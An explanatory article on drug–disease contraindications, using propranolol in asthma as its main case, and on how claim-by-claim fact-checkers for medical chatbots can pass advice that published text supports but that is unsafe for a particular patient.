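# Drug–disease contraindications and the safety of text-supported medical claims

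## Drug warnings and automated fact-checking: the background

A contraindication is a condition in which a patient should not take a drug because the risk outweighs any benefit. Doctors and pharmacists check for contraindications before they prescribe or dispense a drug, and software that answers medical questions must account for them too. Developers often test such software by checking whether published text supports each statement in its answers, but an answer can pass that test and still recommend a drug to someone who must not take it.

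Suppose an adult with asthma asks a chatbot how to prevent migraines. The chatbot recommends propranolol, a beta-blocker, which is a type of drug that reduces the effect of adrenaline on the heart and other organs. It cites a real guideline that the American College of Physicians issued in February 2025. The guideline suggests that clinicians start with a single drug, and propranolol is one of the five it lists (ACP, 2025). The guideline's journal record, *Prevention of episodic migraine headache* (2025), describes all three of its recommendations as conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, but the citation is accurate and the guideline supports the chatbot's statement.

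The advice is nonetheless wrong for this reader. DrugCentral, an online drug database, reproduces the official prescribing text for propranolol, which lists bronchial asthma as one of four contraindications. Propranolol blocks beta-1 receptors, which are mostly in the heart, and beta-2 receptors in smooth muscle, including the muscle around the airways. Blocking the beta-2 receptors makes that muscle constrict, so the drug may worsen breathing in people with asthma or emphysema, according to DrugCentral. The reader would also gain little by taking this risk, because three of the guideline's five drugs (valproate, venlafaxine and amitriptyline) are not beta-blockers, and the guideline panel judged the net benefit of all the treatments to be similar.

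In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 13 types of error from earlier studies of medical AI and asked a panel of clinicians to review the list. One type is the "missed contraindication", and their example is a chatbot that tells a pregnant patient to take isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Their category also includes dangerous combinations of drugs. The narrower term *contraindication violation* means advice to use a drug in a patient who has a condition that rules it out.

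### Labels, language models and retrieved documents

An *indication* is a condition that a regulator has approved a drug to treat. Migraine prevention is an indication for propranolol in the United States. Indications and contraindications both appear in the *drug label*, a long prescribing document approved by a regulator and written mainly for professionals. The European equivalent is the Summary of Product Characteristics. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the label for Inderal LA, a long-acting form of propranolol. It covers what the drug does and how the body absorbs and breaks it down. According to the label, nobody has established how propranolol prevents migraine.

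The chatbot in the example runs on a *language model*, a program that has learned patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Language models write fluently whether or not what they write is true, and their training text goes out of date. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) is a common remedy. The software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from those passages, usually with citations.

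CORA, a dermatology system, shows the steps. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built it and describe it in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. For ordinary exam-style questions, CORA searches 72 clinical guidelines and a standard textbook for the 50 passages closest in meaning to the question. A language model then judges whether they are sufficient to answer it. If not, the model rewrites the search and tries again, for at most three rounds. The ten best passages then go to the model that writes the answer.

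Chanda and colleagues also measured how citations affect readers. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and its sources. They rated whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own. The system helped overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The worrying cases are those in which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. When the physicians saw no supporting citation, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that a citation did support CORA's wrong answer, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small and the groups were based on the physicians' own ratings, so the study cannot prove that the citations caused the difference. It does suggest that a plausible source can lead even physicians to give up a correct answer, and the asthma patient in the example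 is unlikely to have medical training.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Nobody can read every answer that a medical chatbot gives, so developers automate the checking. The usual method has four steps, which *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with an example. A massage therapist with cysts in both wrists asks how long recovery would take if they were removed. The chatbot replies, in part, that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks away from physically demanding jobs, such as massage therapy.

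1. **Split the answer.** A language model breaks each sentence into *atomic claims*, single statements that a checker can test one at a time. The sentence about time off work yields two: that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks away from demanding physical jobs after this surgery, and that massage therapy is such a job.
2. **Fetch passages.** The software uses each claim as a search query. MedScore takes the five most relevant passages from a collection of research abstracts, medical reference works, textbooks and Wikipedia. For the claim about surgeons it found, among others, a study of soldiers returning to duty after wrist surgery.
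3. **Give a verdict.** Another language model reads the claim beside the passages and decides whether they support it.
4. **Report the share supported.** The score for the answer is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

In the wrist example, the verdict was "False" because the soldiers' study contained no specific recommendation about time off work. "False" is an odd label here, since the study did not contradict the claim either. MedScore allows only two verdicts, so it labels a claim "False" whether the passages refute it or leave it open.

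Many checkers therefore use three verdicts. *Entail* means that the passages support the claim, *Contradict* means that they imply it is false, and *Neutral* means that they do neither. The names come from natural language inference, the task of deciding what follows from a given text. Older fact-checking datasets use "Supported", "Refuted" and "Not Enough Info" for much the same distinctions. The claim about surgeons would be Neutral on that study alone. These verdicts describe *textual support*, the relation between a claim and passages from which a reader would conclude that the claim is true. They do not indicate whether it would be safe to act on the claim.

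Suppose the migraine answer contains four atomic claims: propranolol is a beta-blocker; the American College of Physicians suggests it as one of the first drugs to try against migraine; that recommendation rests on low-certainty evidence; and nobody has established how the drug prevents migraine. Together, the guideline and the label support all four claims, so the answer scores 100% even though the patient has asthma, which is a contraindication to propranolol.

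### FActScore and what followed in medicine

Claim-by-claim scoring took its present form in 2023, when Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out to measure how accurate language models are when they write at length. Scoring whole sentences was too coarse. A sentence from ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Min and colleagues scored the pieces instead. For an answer *y* that splits into a set of atomic claims *A*, and a chosen source of knowledge *C*, the score is

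$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. A model's overall FActScore is the average of *f* over all the prompts that it answers, leaving out those it declines. The score is always relative to *C*. It measures agreement with a source that the user has decided to trust, which is a more modest thing than truth.

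They tested the method on biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. Human annotators marked each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the person. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web and cited what it found, scored 71.5%. PerplexityAI's citations were a poor guide to which sentences were supported, since they accompanied 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones. Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, whose best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores.

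The formula rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the scorer, restates:

- whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate;
- every claim matters equally;
- the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Medicine fits them less well because studies and guidelines disagree, and because a wrong drug does far more harm than a wrong publication date, though each counts as exactly one wrong claim.

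FActScore also measures precision, not recall, so it counts errors in what an answer contains but not what the answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that gets the facts right but never explains how she regained her place in the succession and became queen. An answer about propranolol that never mentions asthma has the same kind of gap, with worse consequences.

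The method spread anyway. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, observe that most current fact-checking pipelines descend from FActScore, and Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, call checking claims against retrieved medical text the dominant way of detecting false statements at scale in clinical settings. (It is not the only way to grade medical AI. Farrow and colleagues give the leading place to rubrics, lists of criteria against which a grader scores each answer.)

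Much of the medical work has gone into the splitting step, because medical advice is harder to split into separate claims than a biography. "Take ibuprofen for your pain" is an instruction, which a checker has to turn into a statement before it can look for support. Conditional sentences are harder still. A splitter built on FActScore's method took a sentence beginning "If the tests are rare or uncommon" and produced the unconditional claim that the tests are rare. MedScore instructs the model to keep such conditions attached to the claim, and reports up to three times as many valid claims as earlier methods.

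Better splitting has not made the verdicts dependable. Huang and colleagues tested a checker on chatbot answers about mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked the factual errors. With the best of four search methods and GPT-5.4 as the judge, the checker refuted only 25.6% of those errors. Some of the misses are ordinary failures of search or reasoning, which better tools may reduce. The propranolol answer is a different problem, because its advice is dangerous even though the search finds the right guideline and the verdicts are correct.

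### Bringing in a database of medical facts

One response is to consult a second kind of source, a *knowledge graph*, which is a database that stores facts as links between two things. Each link, or *edge*, has a type, such as "treats" in "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes". Other types of edge can record that a drug causes a side effect, or that it should not be given to people with a particular disease. A checker can write an atomic claim in the same three-part form and compare it with the graph directly, without depending on which passages the search returned.

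*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, January 2026) proposed combining the two sources. It points out that retrieved passages can support a claim linguistically even when the claim violates a known contraindication between a drug and a disease. Its example is the statement that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, which a passage can appear to support if it doesn't mention Reye's syndrome. Doctors avoid giving aspirin to such children because it is linked to this rare illness, which damages the brain and liver.

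The aspirin claim is false, and a fuller search could show this. The propranolol answer makes only true claims, so the danger is apparent only when someone checks the recommendation against the patient's asthma. A database that records the contraindication could help in both cases if the checker knows which drug and condition to look up.

Why can advice that published text supports still be unsafe for the person who receives it, and does the fault lie in the medical literature, the databases or the way checkers use them? How much should a contraindication violation count in a medical AI system's score, given that the standard formula treats it as one claim among many?

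## What a contraindication is and how strict it is

In the United States, a contraindication is a situation in which patients should not take a drug because the risk "clearly outweighs any possible therapeutic benefit" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). The situation may be a disease or the patient's age, sex or other treatment. Manufacturers must describe contraindications on the label. They may list only known hazards, not theoretical possibilities, and must write "None" if they know of no contraindications.

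The FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), a nonbinding guide for manufacturers, explains how to apply this rule. A harmful reaction that doctors have observed should ordinarily become a contraindication only if there is well-established evidence that the drug causes it and the risk outweighs the potential benefit to any patient in that situation. If some people with a disease would gain more from the drug than they risk, the hazard normally belongs among the label's warnings instead. A reaction that nobody has yet observed can also justify a contraindication if the drug's pharmacology makes it highly likely or if animal studies raise substantial concern, for example about birth defects.

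European practice is somewhat broader. Under the European Commission's *A Guideline on Summary of Product Characteristics* (2009), a contraindication is a situation in which a patient must not receive the medicine for safety reasons. Lack of data alone does not justify a contraindication, but manufacturers may rule out a combination of drugs for "strong theoretical reasons". They must also always list allergy to the active substance or any other ingredient, whereas the FDA wants allergy listed only if allergic reactions have occurred or data from similar drugs suggest that they will.

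The labels differ accordingly. The pharmacologists Then, Andrikyan and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics*, compared labels for the same 158 drugs in three countries. They counted only entries that firmly rule a drug out, not weaker wording such as "should not", and found an average of 11.7 per drug in Germany, 9.0 in the United Kingdom and 4.6 in the United States. The rules explain only part of this, because the British and German labels followed the same European guideline. Sixteen of the American labels had no such entry, though some listed situations in the weaker wording. One of the sixteen was for topiramate, another drug that prevents migraine, whose US label does warn of harm to the fetus. The lack of a firm contraindication is therefore poor evidence that a drug is safe for everyone, and the same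 advice can violate a German label but not an American one.

### Related terms on the label

Several other terms describe drug risks or limits on a drug's use, and a checker that confuses them will give wrong verdicts.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contraindication | A situation that rules the drug out | Propranolol for a patient with asthma |
| Warning or precaution | A significant risk that the doctor has to weigh or manage | Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause serious bleeding, so patients need regular blood tests |
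| Adverse reaction | An unwanted effect that the drug appears to cause | Metformin can cause diarrhea |
| Drug–drug interaction | A change in one drug's effect or level because of another | Ciclosporin, a transplant drug, raises blood levels of dabigatran, which prevents clots |
| Off-label use | Use for a purpose that the regulator has not approved | Amitriptyline, which the FDA approved for depression, to prevent migraine |

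These categories overlap. The interaction between ciclosporin and dabigatran is dangerous enough that European labels also list the combination as a contraindication. But off-label use need not be dangerous. The American College of Physicians, for example, includes amitriptyline, an off-label treatment for migraine, among the drugs it suggests trying first. If an unapproved use is common and carries a significant risk, the FDA can require a specific warning about it.

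A warning can concern a harm as serious as a fatal reaction. The manufacturer must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm, even if the link is not yet certain. The FDA can also require a *boxed warning*, a short, prominent notice about a contraindication or another serious risk, particularly one that may lead to death or serious injury. Software that reads only the contraindications section will therefore miss some of the most serious risks on a label.

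### Absolute, relative and conditional

A contraindication is *absolute* if it rules a drug out for every patient with the condition, and *relative* if it leaves room for judgment. According to the Therapeutic Research Center's *Dispensing / Prescribing Against Labeled Warnings*, people in the field usually treat the entries in a US label's contraindications section as absolute and look for relative ones among the warnings. The European guideline makes a similar division, with a warnings section for conditions in which a patient could take the drug if the doctor meets certain requirements, such as monthly liver tests.

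Manufacturers do not always keep to this division. The contraindications sections of the British labels for aspirin and atenolol, a beta-blocker, began with the weaker phrase "should not", so the study by Then and colleagues counted no absolute contraindications for either drug. Even when a contraindication is absolute, American doctors may legally prescribe the drug, but doing so increases their risk of liability, according to Pharmacist's Letter's *whether it's legal to prescribe against a contraindication*.

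Many entries also apply only under further conditions:

- Dose. The British label for rosuvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, has contraindications that apply only to the 40 mg dose. Then and colleagues found dose-related entries on 16 German and 14 British labels, but on none of the American ones.
- Route. Some entries apply only to one way of giving the drug, such as injection into a muscle.
- Age and subtype of disease. US labels for many combined contraceptive pills rule them out for women over 35 who have any kind of migraine. For younger women, they rule out the pill only if the migraine comes with aura, which is a set of temporary symptoms such as flashing lights.
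- Kidney function. Metformin, a diabetes drug, is ruled out only below a certain level of kidney function.
- Purpose. In the United States, pregnancy is an absolute contraindication to valproate for preventing migraine. For epilepsy, a doctor may still prescribe it to a pregnant woman if other drugs have failed, since uncontrolled seizures are dangerous too.

A database entry that records only that valproate is contraindicated in pregnancy would be correct for patients with migraine but misleading for some patients with epilepsy.

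### Beta-blockers and asthma

The propranolol label lists "bronchial asthma" with none of these qualifications, so the contraindication applies whatever the dose or the severity of the disease. Propranolol is a *non-selective* beta-blocker, which means it blocks both beta-1 and beta-2 receptors. *Selective* beta-blockers, such as atenolol, bisoprolol and metoprolol, act mainly on beta-1 receptors. They should therefore be safer for people with asthma, but they still block some beta-2 receptors at ordinary doses.

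Researchers have tested this in small trials by giving people with asthma a beta-blocker and measuring FEV1, the volume of air a person can force out in one second. *Adverse respiratory effect of acute beta-blocker exposure in asthma* (Morales and colleagues, 2014), summarized in NEJM Journal Watch, pooled such trials. Non-selective drugs lowered FEV1 by 10% on average. Symptoms worsened in one patient in 13 on non-selective drugs and one in 33 on selective drugs. Selectivity does not remove the risk, because FEV1 falls of 20% or more were about as common with selective drugs (one patient in eight) as with non-selective ones (one in nine). Non-selective drugs also reduced patients' response to rescue inhalers by 20%. These inhalers open the airways by stimulating beta-2 receptors, which non-selective drugs block, so a drug like propranolol can both provoke an attack and make it harder to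 treat.

A more recent analysis, *An updated insight into the effect of β-adrenergic receptor antagonists (β-blockers)* (Marko and Pawliczak, 2025), had similar results. Non-selective drugs lowered FEV1 by 0.74 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. Selective drugs lowered it by 0.21, which was not statistically significant. Most of the trials had fewer than 20 participants, and many measured breathing only a couple of hours after a dose.

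Morales, Lipworth and colleagues (2017), in *Respiratory effect of beta-blockers in people with asthma and cardiovascular disease*, used records of everyday care for 35,502 adults in Britain who were being treated for both conditions. They compared recent beta-blocker use in patients who had an asthma attack and similar patients who had not. Patients on selective drugs had moderate attacks at 0.97 times the rate of patients on no beta-blocker (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.11) and severe attacks at 0.87 times the rate (0.57 to 1.35). Patients who had just started a non-selective drug at a low or moderate dose had moderate attacks at 5.16 times the rate (1.83 to 14.54).

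The second result is uncertain because only six of the patients who had attacks were in that group. An even larger increase, a twelvefold rise in severe attacks among long-term users of high doses, is based on a single patient. Long-term users of low or moderate doses showed no increase, perhaps because those who reacted badly had already stopped. The study also left out propranolol, since British doctors prescribe it mainly for conditions other than heart disease. The study therefore supports the distinction between the two kinds of beta-blocker but does not establish how dangerous propranolol is.

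Some evidence is less favorable to selective drugs. In *Do beta-adrenergic blocking agents increase asthma exacerbation?*, a pooled analysis of randomized trials, people with asthma had more attacks on both propranolol and the selective drug metoprolol than on placebo. Taking a beta-blocker as eye drops, as some people with glaucoma do, does not reliably avoid the risk either. The NHS's *Respiratory effect of beta blocker eye drops in asthma* summarizes trials in which non-selective drops reduced FEV1 by 10.9% on average, with a fall of at least 20% in one patient in three.

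Morales and colleagues note that some national guidelines allow selective beta-blockers case by case, while others advise people with asthma to avoid the whole class. Marko and Pawliczak would consider a selective drug only if the patient has a strong reason to take it, such as heart failure or a recent heart attack, and only with monitoring. Migraine prevention is a much weaker reason. Metoprolol is the other beta-blocker on the American College of Physicians' list, but a patient with asthma has little reason to choose it over the drugs there that are not beta-blockers.

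### Two contraindications that changed

Heart failure was once a standard reason to avoid beta-blockers. The concern was reasonable, because blocking beta-1 receptors weakens the heart's contractions and can make a heart with little reserve fail, according to a US label for propranolol (*Propanolol PI*). In the 1990s, however, large trials found that certain beta-blockers reduced deaths when doctors started them at low doses in stable patients. Guidelines now recommend bisoprolol, carvedilol or slow-release metoprolol for people with chronic heart failure whose hearts pump weakly. The benefit is large enough to affect the advice on lung disease too. An early version of the Cochrane review *Cardioselective beta-blockers for reversible airway disease* concluded that doctors should not withhold selective beta-blockers from heart failure patients who also have mild or moderate airway disease,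 but that long-term safety was not yet established.

The reversal did not extend to every patient with heart failure, because starting a beta-blocker during an acute episode can still be dangerous. "Heart failure" alone is therefore too coarse for a checker, which must also account for whether the condition is stable and which beta-blocker and dose the answer recommends.

The FDA has changed the kidney measurement that determines when metformin is contraindicated. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, and if they fail, the drug can build up and contribute to lactic acidosis, a rare but often fatal excess of acid in the blood. The US label used to rule out metformin for men with at least 1.5 milligrams of creatinine, a waste product, per deciliter of blood, and for women with at least 1.4. In April 2016 the FDA replaced these limits with ones based on the estimated glomerular filtration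 rate (eGFR), which takes age and sex into account and indicates how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. Metformin is now contraindicated below an eGFR of 30. Between 30 and 45, doctors should not start patients on it but may continue it if the benefits still outweigh the risks.

The difference affects many patients. For example, a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.5 has an eGFR of about 56 by the formula now in common use. The old label ruled out metformin for him, but the new one does not. A checker using documents written before 2016 would therefore report a contraindication violation in advice that is now correct.

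### Turning labels into rules for software

A numerical limit such as an eGFR of 30 is easy for software to apply, but most contraindications are harder to turn into rules. *Development and analysis of a SmPC-based machine-readable dataset of contraindications* (Schechner, Andrikyan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this for the 688 drugs that German doctors prescribe most. The researchers read the contraindications section of each label by hand, then searched the sections on warnings, interactions and pregnancy for contraindications that manufacturers had placed there instead. A second researcher checked the results. They found 4,676 contraindications, a median of five per label.

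Two researchers then independently expressed each entry in codes that hospital computers already store, such as diagnosis codes, laboratory results, procedures and prescriptions, and a third settled disagreements. A prescription can serve as evidence of a disease if doctors use the drug for nothing else. For example, a prescription for roflumilast indicates chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

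Only 2,129 of the 4,676 entries (45.5%) became usable rules. Entries about clinical conditions were both the most common and the hardest to convert.

| What rules the drug out | Found on labels | Usable as rules | Share usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinical condition | 4,072 | 1,652 | 41% |
| Poor kidney function | 108 | 83 | 77% |
| A group of other drugs | 181 | 140 | 77% |
| A single other drug | 315 | 254 | 81% |

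Of the 2,547 entries that failed, 820 concerned allergy to the drug itself. Another 635 depended on additional conditions, and 382 had no suitable code. Vague wording repeatedly caused problems. For example, the team could not code "clinically relevant hypertension" because doctors would first have to agree on what counts as relevant. They also excluded every entry that depended on dose or applied only to a particular route or period of time.

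These exclusions were partly a choice. Schechner and colleagues wanted few false alarms because doctors who see too many irrelevant alerts begin to ignore all of them. A team with more experts or a higher tolerance for errors could have coded more. But Then and colleagues had similar difficulty using different criteria. They judged 62.5% of contraindications on labels from three countries impossible to code and 26.8% unclear to a human prescriber, including three-quarters of those about the liver.

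A short list of common conditions would not solve the problem either. The ten most frequent entries, led by severe liver insufficiency and pregnancy, make up only 19.1% of the usable rules, and asthma appears 16 times.

### When a listed contraindication does not settle the matter

The simplest rule for a checker, and a sensible starting point, is that recommending a drug is unsafe whenever the patient has a contraindication listed on its label. This rule can be hard to apply because even specialists often disagree about whether a patient has the condition that the label describes. In *Physicians' and pharmacists' perspective on clarity and clinical relevance of absolute contraindications*, Andrikyan, Sponfeldner and colleagues (2025) gave 27 physicians and 27 pharmacists, all experts in medication safety, short descriptions of patients and asked in 17 cases whether the patient formally met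 a contraindication on the label. All 54 experts agreed in only one case. For simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, the label rules out patients with "active liver disease". The survey offered ten interpretations of this phrase, and at least six experts chose each of them.

In 24 cases, the experts also judged whether the contraindication mattered clinically. A majority thought it did in 17, so a formal violation might not be a serious error in the other seven. Andrikyan and colleagues deliberately chose contraindications that doctors often miss or ignore, so the level of disagreement is probably higher than it would be for a random selection. The experts' main reasons for going against a label were that doctors could monitor the patient, that no alternative treatment existed, or that the situation was acute or severe.

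Some labels may also be broader than the evidence requires. According to Then and colleagues, manufacturers may sometimes choose broad wording to pass legal responsibility to the prescriber. If doctors follow such wording literally, some patients will go without a drug that would help them.

The simple rule therefore fails if the patient does not fit the listed contraindication, if the listing is out of date or applies to a different drug, dose or purpose, or if the patient's need is great enough to justify the risk and a doctor can manage it. None of these exceptions justifies advising the patient with asthma to take propranolol for migraine. Propranolol's own label lists asthma of any severity as a contraindication, the reason for the warning is well understood, and the patient has other drugs to try and no emergency that would justify the risk.

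## How a claim can be supported by text and still be unsafe

A claim-by-claim check can, without error, approve a chatbot's advice to take propranolol for migraine, because the guideline supports that advice. But a checker that measures only support can approve a false claim, or a true one that would injure the person who acts on it.

### Support, truth and safety

A claim has *textual support* from a set of passages if a competent reader who read all of them in full would conclude that the claim is true. The reader may use ordinary knowledge of language and medical vocabulary, but no other information about the drug, so the same claim can have support from one set of passages and none from another. A checker's verdict of "entail" is a program's estimate of what this reader would conclude, and the estimate can be wrong.

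If propranolol prevents migraine, the claim that it does is true whatever passages a search returns. Whether acting on the claim is safe, however, depends on the patient, because it is safe only when the risk to that patient is no greater than the likely benefit. A checker that receives a claim and some passages, but no information about the patient, cannot judge this.

All eight combinations of the three properties can occur.

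| Supported? | True? | Safe to act on? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | "Propranolol helps prevent migraine," checked against the guideline, for an adult with no contraindication |
| Yes | Yes | No | The same claim and guideline, for an adult with asthma |
| Yes | No | Yes | "Metformin is ruled out for a man with a creatinine level of 1.5," checked against a label from before 2016, for a 50-year-old who can take another drug |
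| Yes | No | No | "Aspirin is a suitable treatment for fever in a child with flu," checked against a textbook older than the warnings about Reye's syndrome |
| No | Yes | Yes | "Amitriptyline helps prevent migraine," checked against its US label, which covers depression, for an adult with no contraindication |
| No | Yes | No | "Valproate helps prevent migraine," checked against passages about epilepsy alone, for a pregnant woman |
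| No | No | Yes | "The FDA approved amitriptyline to prevent migraine," checked against its label, for an adult with no contraindication |
| No | No | No | "Propranolol relaxes the airways," checked against its label, for an adult with asthma |

A checker that made no reading errors would approve all four supported claims, including two that are unsafe to act on. It would also mark down the harmless claim that amitriptyline helps prevent migraine, because the passages do not cover that use. Newer documents would correct the verdicts on metformin and aspirin, but not the verdict on propranolol for the patient with asthma, because that claim is true.

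### The argument in steps

The propranolol example is one case of a general argument:

1. The passages support the claim that drug D treats symptom S.
2. The patient has symptom S and also has condition C.
3. D is contraindicated in C, and no exception applies to this patient.
4. Advice to take D for S therefore rests on a supported claim, yet following it is unsafe for this patient.

Here D is propranolol, S is migraine and C is asthma. The checker tests a claim about only the drug and the symptom, but the danger comes from combining the drug with the condition. The checker can therefore assess every such claim correctly without ever testing for the danger.

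The way claims are usually prepared for checking makes this more likely. "Take ibuprofen for your pain" becomes a statement such as "Ibuprofen relieves pain," which a checker can look up but which no longer refers to the patient. Huang and colleagues, who developed MedScore, class statements about the individual, such as "you are experiencing pain," as unverifiable because no outside collection of documents could confirm them. That makes sense for a factuality score, but a checker following the same reasoning would also discard "you have asthma," the fact that makes the advice dangerous.

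Someone might object that supported but unsafe advice is just advice that nobody has checked properly. A perfect reader with all the evidence would have noticed the word "asthma" on the propranolol label and marked the advice Contradict.

The objection is correct about the claim "This patient, who has asthma, should take propranolol for migraine," which a perfect reader with the drug label would reject. It is wrong about "Propranolol helps prevent migraine." The same reader would still return Entail for that claim after reading every medical document ever published, because the claim is true and more evidence cannot refute it.

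Even for the claim about the patient, the perfect reader succeeds only if the reading is accurate, the passages contain the warning and the patient's condition is part of what the reader has to judge. Unsafe advice can therefore pass for three reasons:

- **Misreading.** The passages contain the warning, but the checker gives the wrong verdict.
- **Silent passages.** The checker reads correctly, but none of the passages mentions the danger.
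- **A missing patient.** The warning may be available, but the checker does not compare it with the patient's condition.

A better language model may correct a misreading, but it cannot find a warning that the passages do not contain or apply a warning to a condition that is not in its input.

### Misreading a warning

Ji and colleagues give a second version of their aspirin example, in which the passage does contain the warning but the checker misreads it. The claim is that aspirin is recommended to treat fever in children with viral infections. The retrieved text describes aspirin as effective for reducing fever and pain. It then mentions children, viral infections and Reye's syndrome, followed by "avoid aspirin" in parentheses.

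A competent reader would conclude that the claim is false, but the checker gave Entail a score of 0.93 out of 1. Only a comparison with a database lowered the score. Ji and colleagues attribute the error to the checker giving too little weight to the negation. Nearly all the important words in the claim also appear in the passage, so a model that relies heavily on similar wording would find a close match even though the word "avoid" reverses the meaning.

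This example does not show how common the error is, but some of their other results suggest that it is not rare. They trained three small language models to reproduce the verdicts of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and combined the models into one checker. They scored the checker on each verdict using F1, which falls when the checker misses cases that deserve the verdict or gives the verdict wrongly. Out of 100, it scored 95.0 for Neutral, 52.8 for Entail and 41.3 for Contradict. Contradict is usually the rarest verdict, so the models have fewer examples to learn from, but it is the one a checker needs when a passage contains a warning.

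GPT-4.1 is itself an uncertain standard. Ji and colleagues gave the same claims and passages to both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The models gave the same verdict on 96.2% of claims from a set of research questions, but on only 32.1% of claims from questions patients had posted on Reddit. Newer models may do better, but a checker that works well on research questions may still work badly on patients' questions.

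Ignoring a qualifier can also cause a false alarm. Some of rosuvastatin's contraindications apply only to the 40 mg dose, and a checker that overlooked this would wrongly object to a recommendation of 10 mg. Making a checker more sensitive to warning words would help with aspirin but could make this kind of mistake more common.

### Misreading a study

Other misreadings overstate what a study can establish, for example by treating a correlation as the effect of a drug. In the British study of everyday care, long-term users of non-selective beta-blockers at low or moderate doses had no increase in asthma attacks. A chatbot could turn this into the claim that long-term use does not provoke asthma attacks, and a checker could find a sentence in the study that appears to confirm it.

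The study does not support the claim that the drug prevents attacks, because doctors did not assign the treatments at random and patients who reacted badly may already have stopped taking it. A careful checker has to distinguish that claim from "people who take this drug have fewer attacks," even though the two share most of their words.

Another mistake is to extend a trial's result to people the trial excluded. Researchers who test propranolol against migraine have good reason to exclude people with asthma, since the drug could harm them. The result applies to people like the participants and provides no evidence about people with asthma. A chatbot that shortens "reduced migraines in the adults studied" to "reduces migraines in adults" has extended the result to adults with asthma.

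The trials of beta-blockers in stable heart failure carry the same risk. "Beta-blockers reduce deaths in heart failure" is a fair summary of that research, but it could be dangerous as advice to someone having an acute episode. A checker should return Neutral if the claim concerns acute heart failure and the passages cover only stable patients, but the shared words "beta-blockers," "deaths" and "heart failure" could lead it to return Entail.

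Tools that doctors already use make errors of this kind. The maker of OpenEvidence, an AI medical search service, says that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. Jessica Bergsbaken, a pharmacist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and her colleagues found that the service summarized research that did not apply to a question about managing a miscarriage, according to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). Such a summary can match its source exactly and still mislead the doctor, because the source concerns a different situation.

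The service also made dosing mistakes for a heart drug, including recommending a dangerously high dose. A wrong dose is not a contraindication violation, but a checker could similarly miss it if it confirmed that the drug treats the condition and ignored the amount. The two errors show that such failures occur in a widely used product, but not how often. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools alongside other resources.

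### Qualifiers lost when an answer is split

A qualifier can also disappear before the checker reads any passage. Suppose a chatbot answers, "Propranolol is a good first choice if you do not have asthma." If the splitter shortens this to "Propranolol is a good first choice," the answer passes because the guideline supports the shorter claim.

The answer was safe in this case because the patient would still see the condition. But a second chatbot that wrote only "Propranolol is a good first choice" would produce the same claim and receive the same score, so the checker cannot distinguish an answer that warned the patient from one that did not.

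Huang and colleagues call such claims *incomplete* and include them in a list of seven ways in which splitting can go wrong:

- An *unverifiable* claim concerns a personal event or offers sympathy, so no reference work could confirm it.
- A *hallucinated* claim adds to or distorts the original sentence.
- An *incomplete* claim has lost a condition or modifier that affected its meaning.
- An *incorrectly structured* claim is not a plain statement. It may be an instruction, for example.
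- A *context-dependent* claim cannot stand alone, often because it contains a vague word such as "they" or "this."
- A *redundant* claim repeats another claim with little change.
- An *omitted* claim is important information that the splitter failed to extract.

The sentence beginning "If the tests are rare or uncommon" also produced the claim "They may recommend that you see a specialist," which omits that condition. In drug advice, the missing condition could be a patient's age, a dose or a disease.

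The team labeled the claims that different splitters produced from three answers to see how common these problems are. The answers were doctors' Reddit replies that a language model had expanded. One of the splitters, VeriScore, uses a model trained specifically for the task. A claim can have more than one fault.

| | FActScore's method | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims produced | 75 | 39 | 10 |
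| Valid claims | 14 (19%) | 28 (72%) | 9 (90%) |
| Incomplete claims | 17 (23%) | 4 (10%) | 0 |
| Context-dependent claims | 21 (28%) | 0 | 0 |

Three answers are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the difference between 19% and 72% valid claims is large. VeriScore's claims look best because it produces so few. Across all 300 answers in the collection, it averaged 3.9 claims per answer, compared with 13.6 for MedScore, and it found no claims in about 15% of answers. A splitter can't distort a sentence it skips, but the checker then never examines the advice in that sentence.

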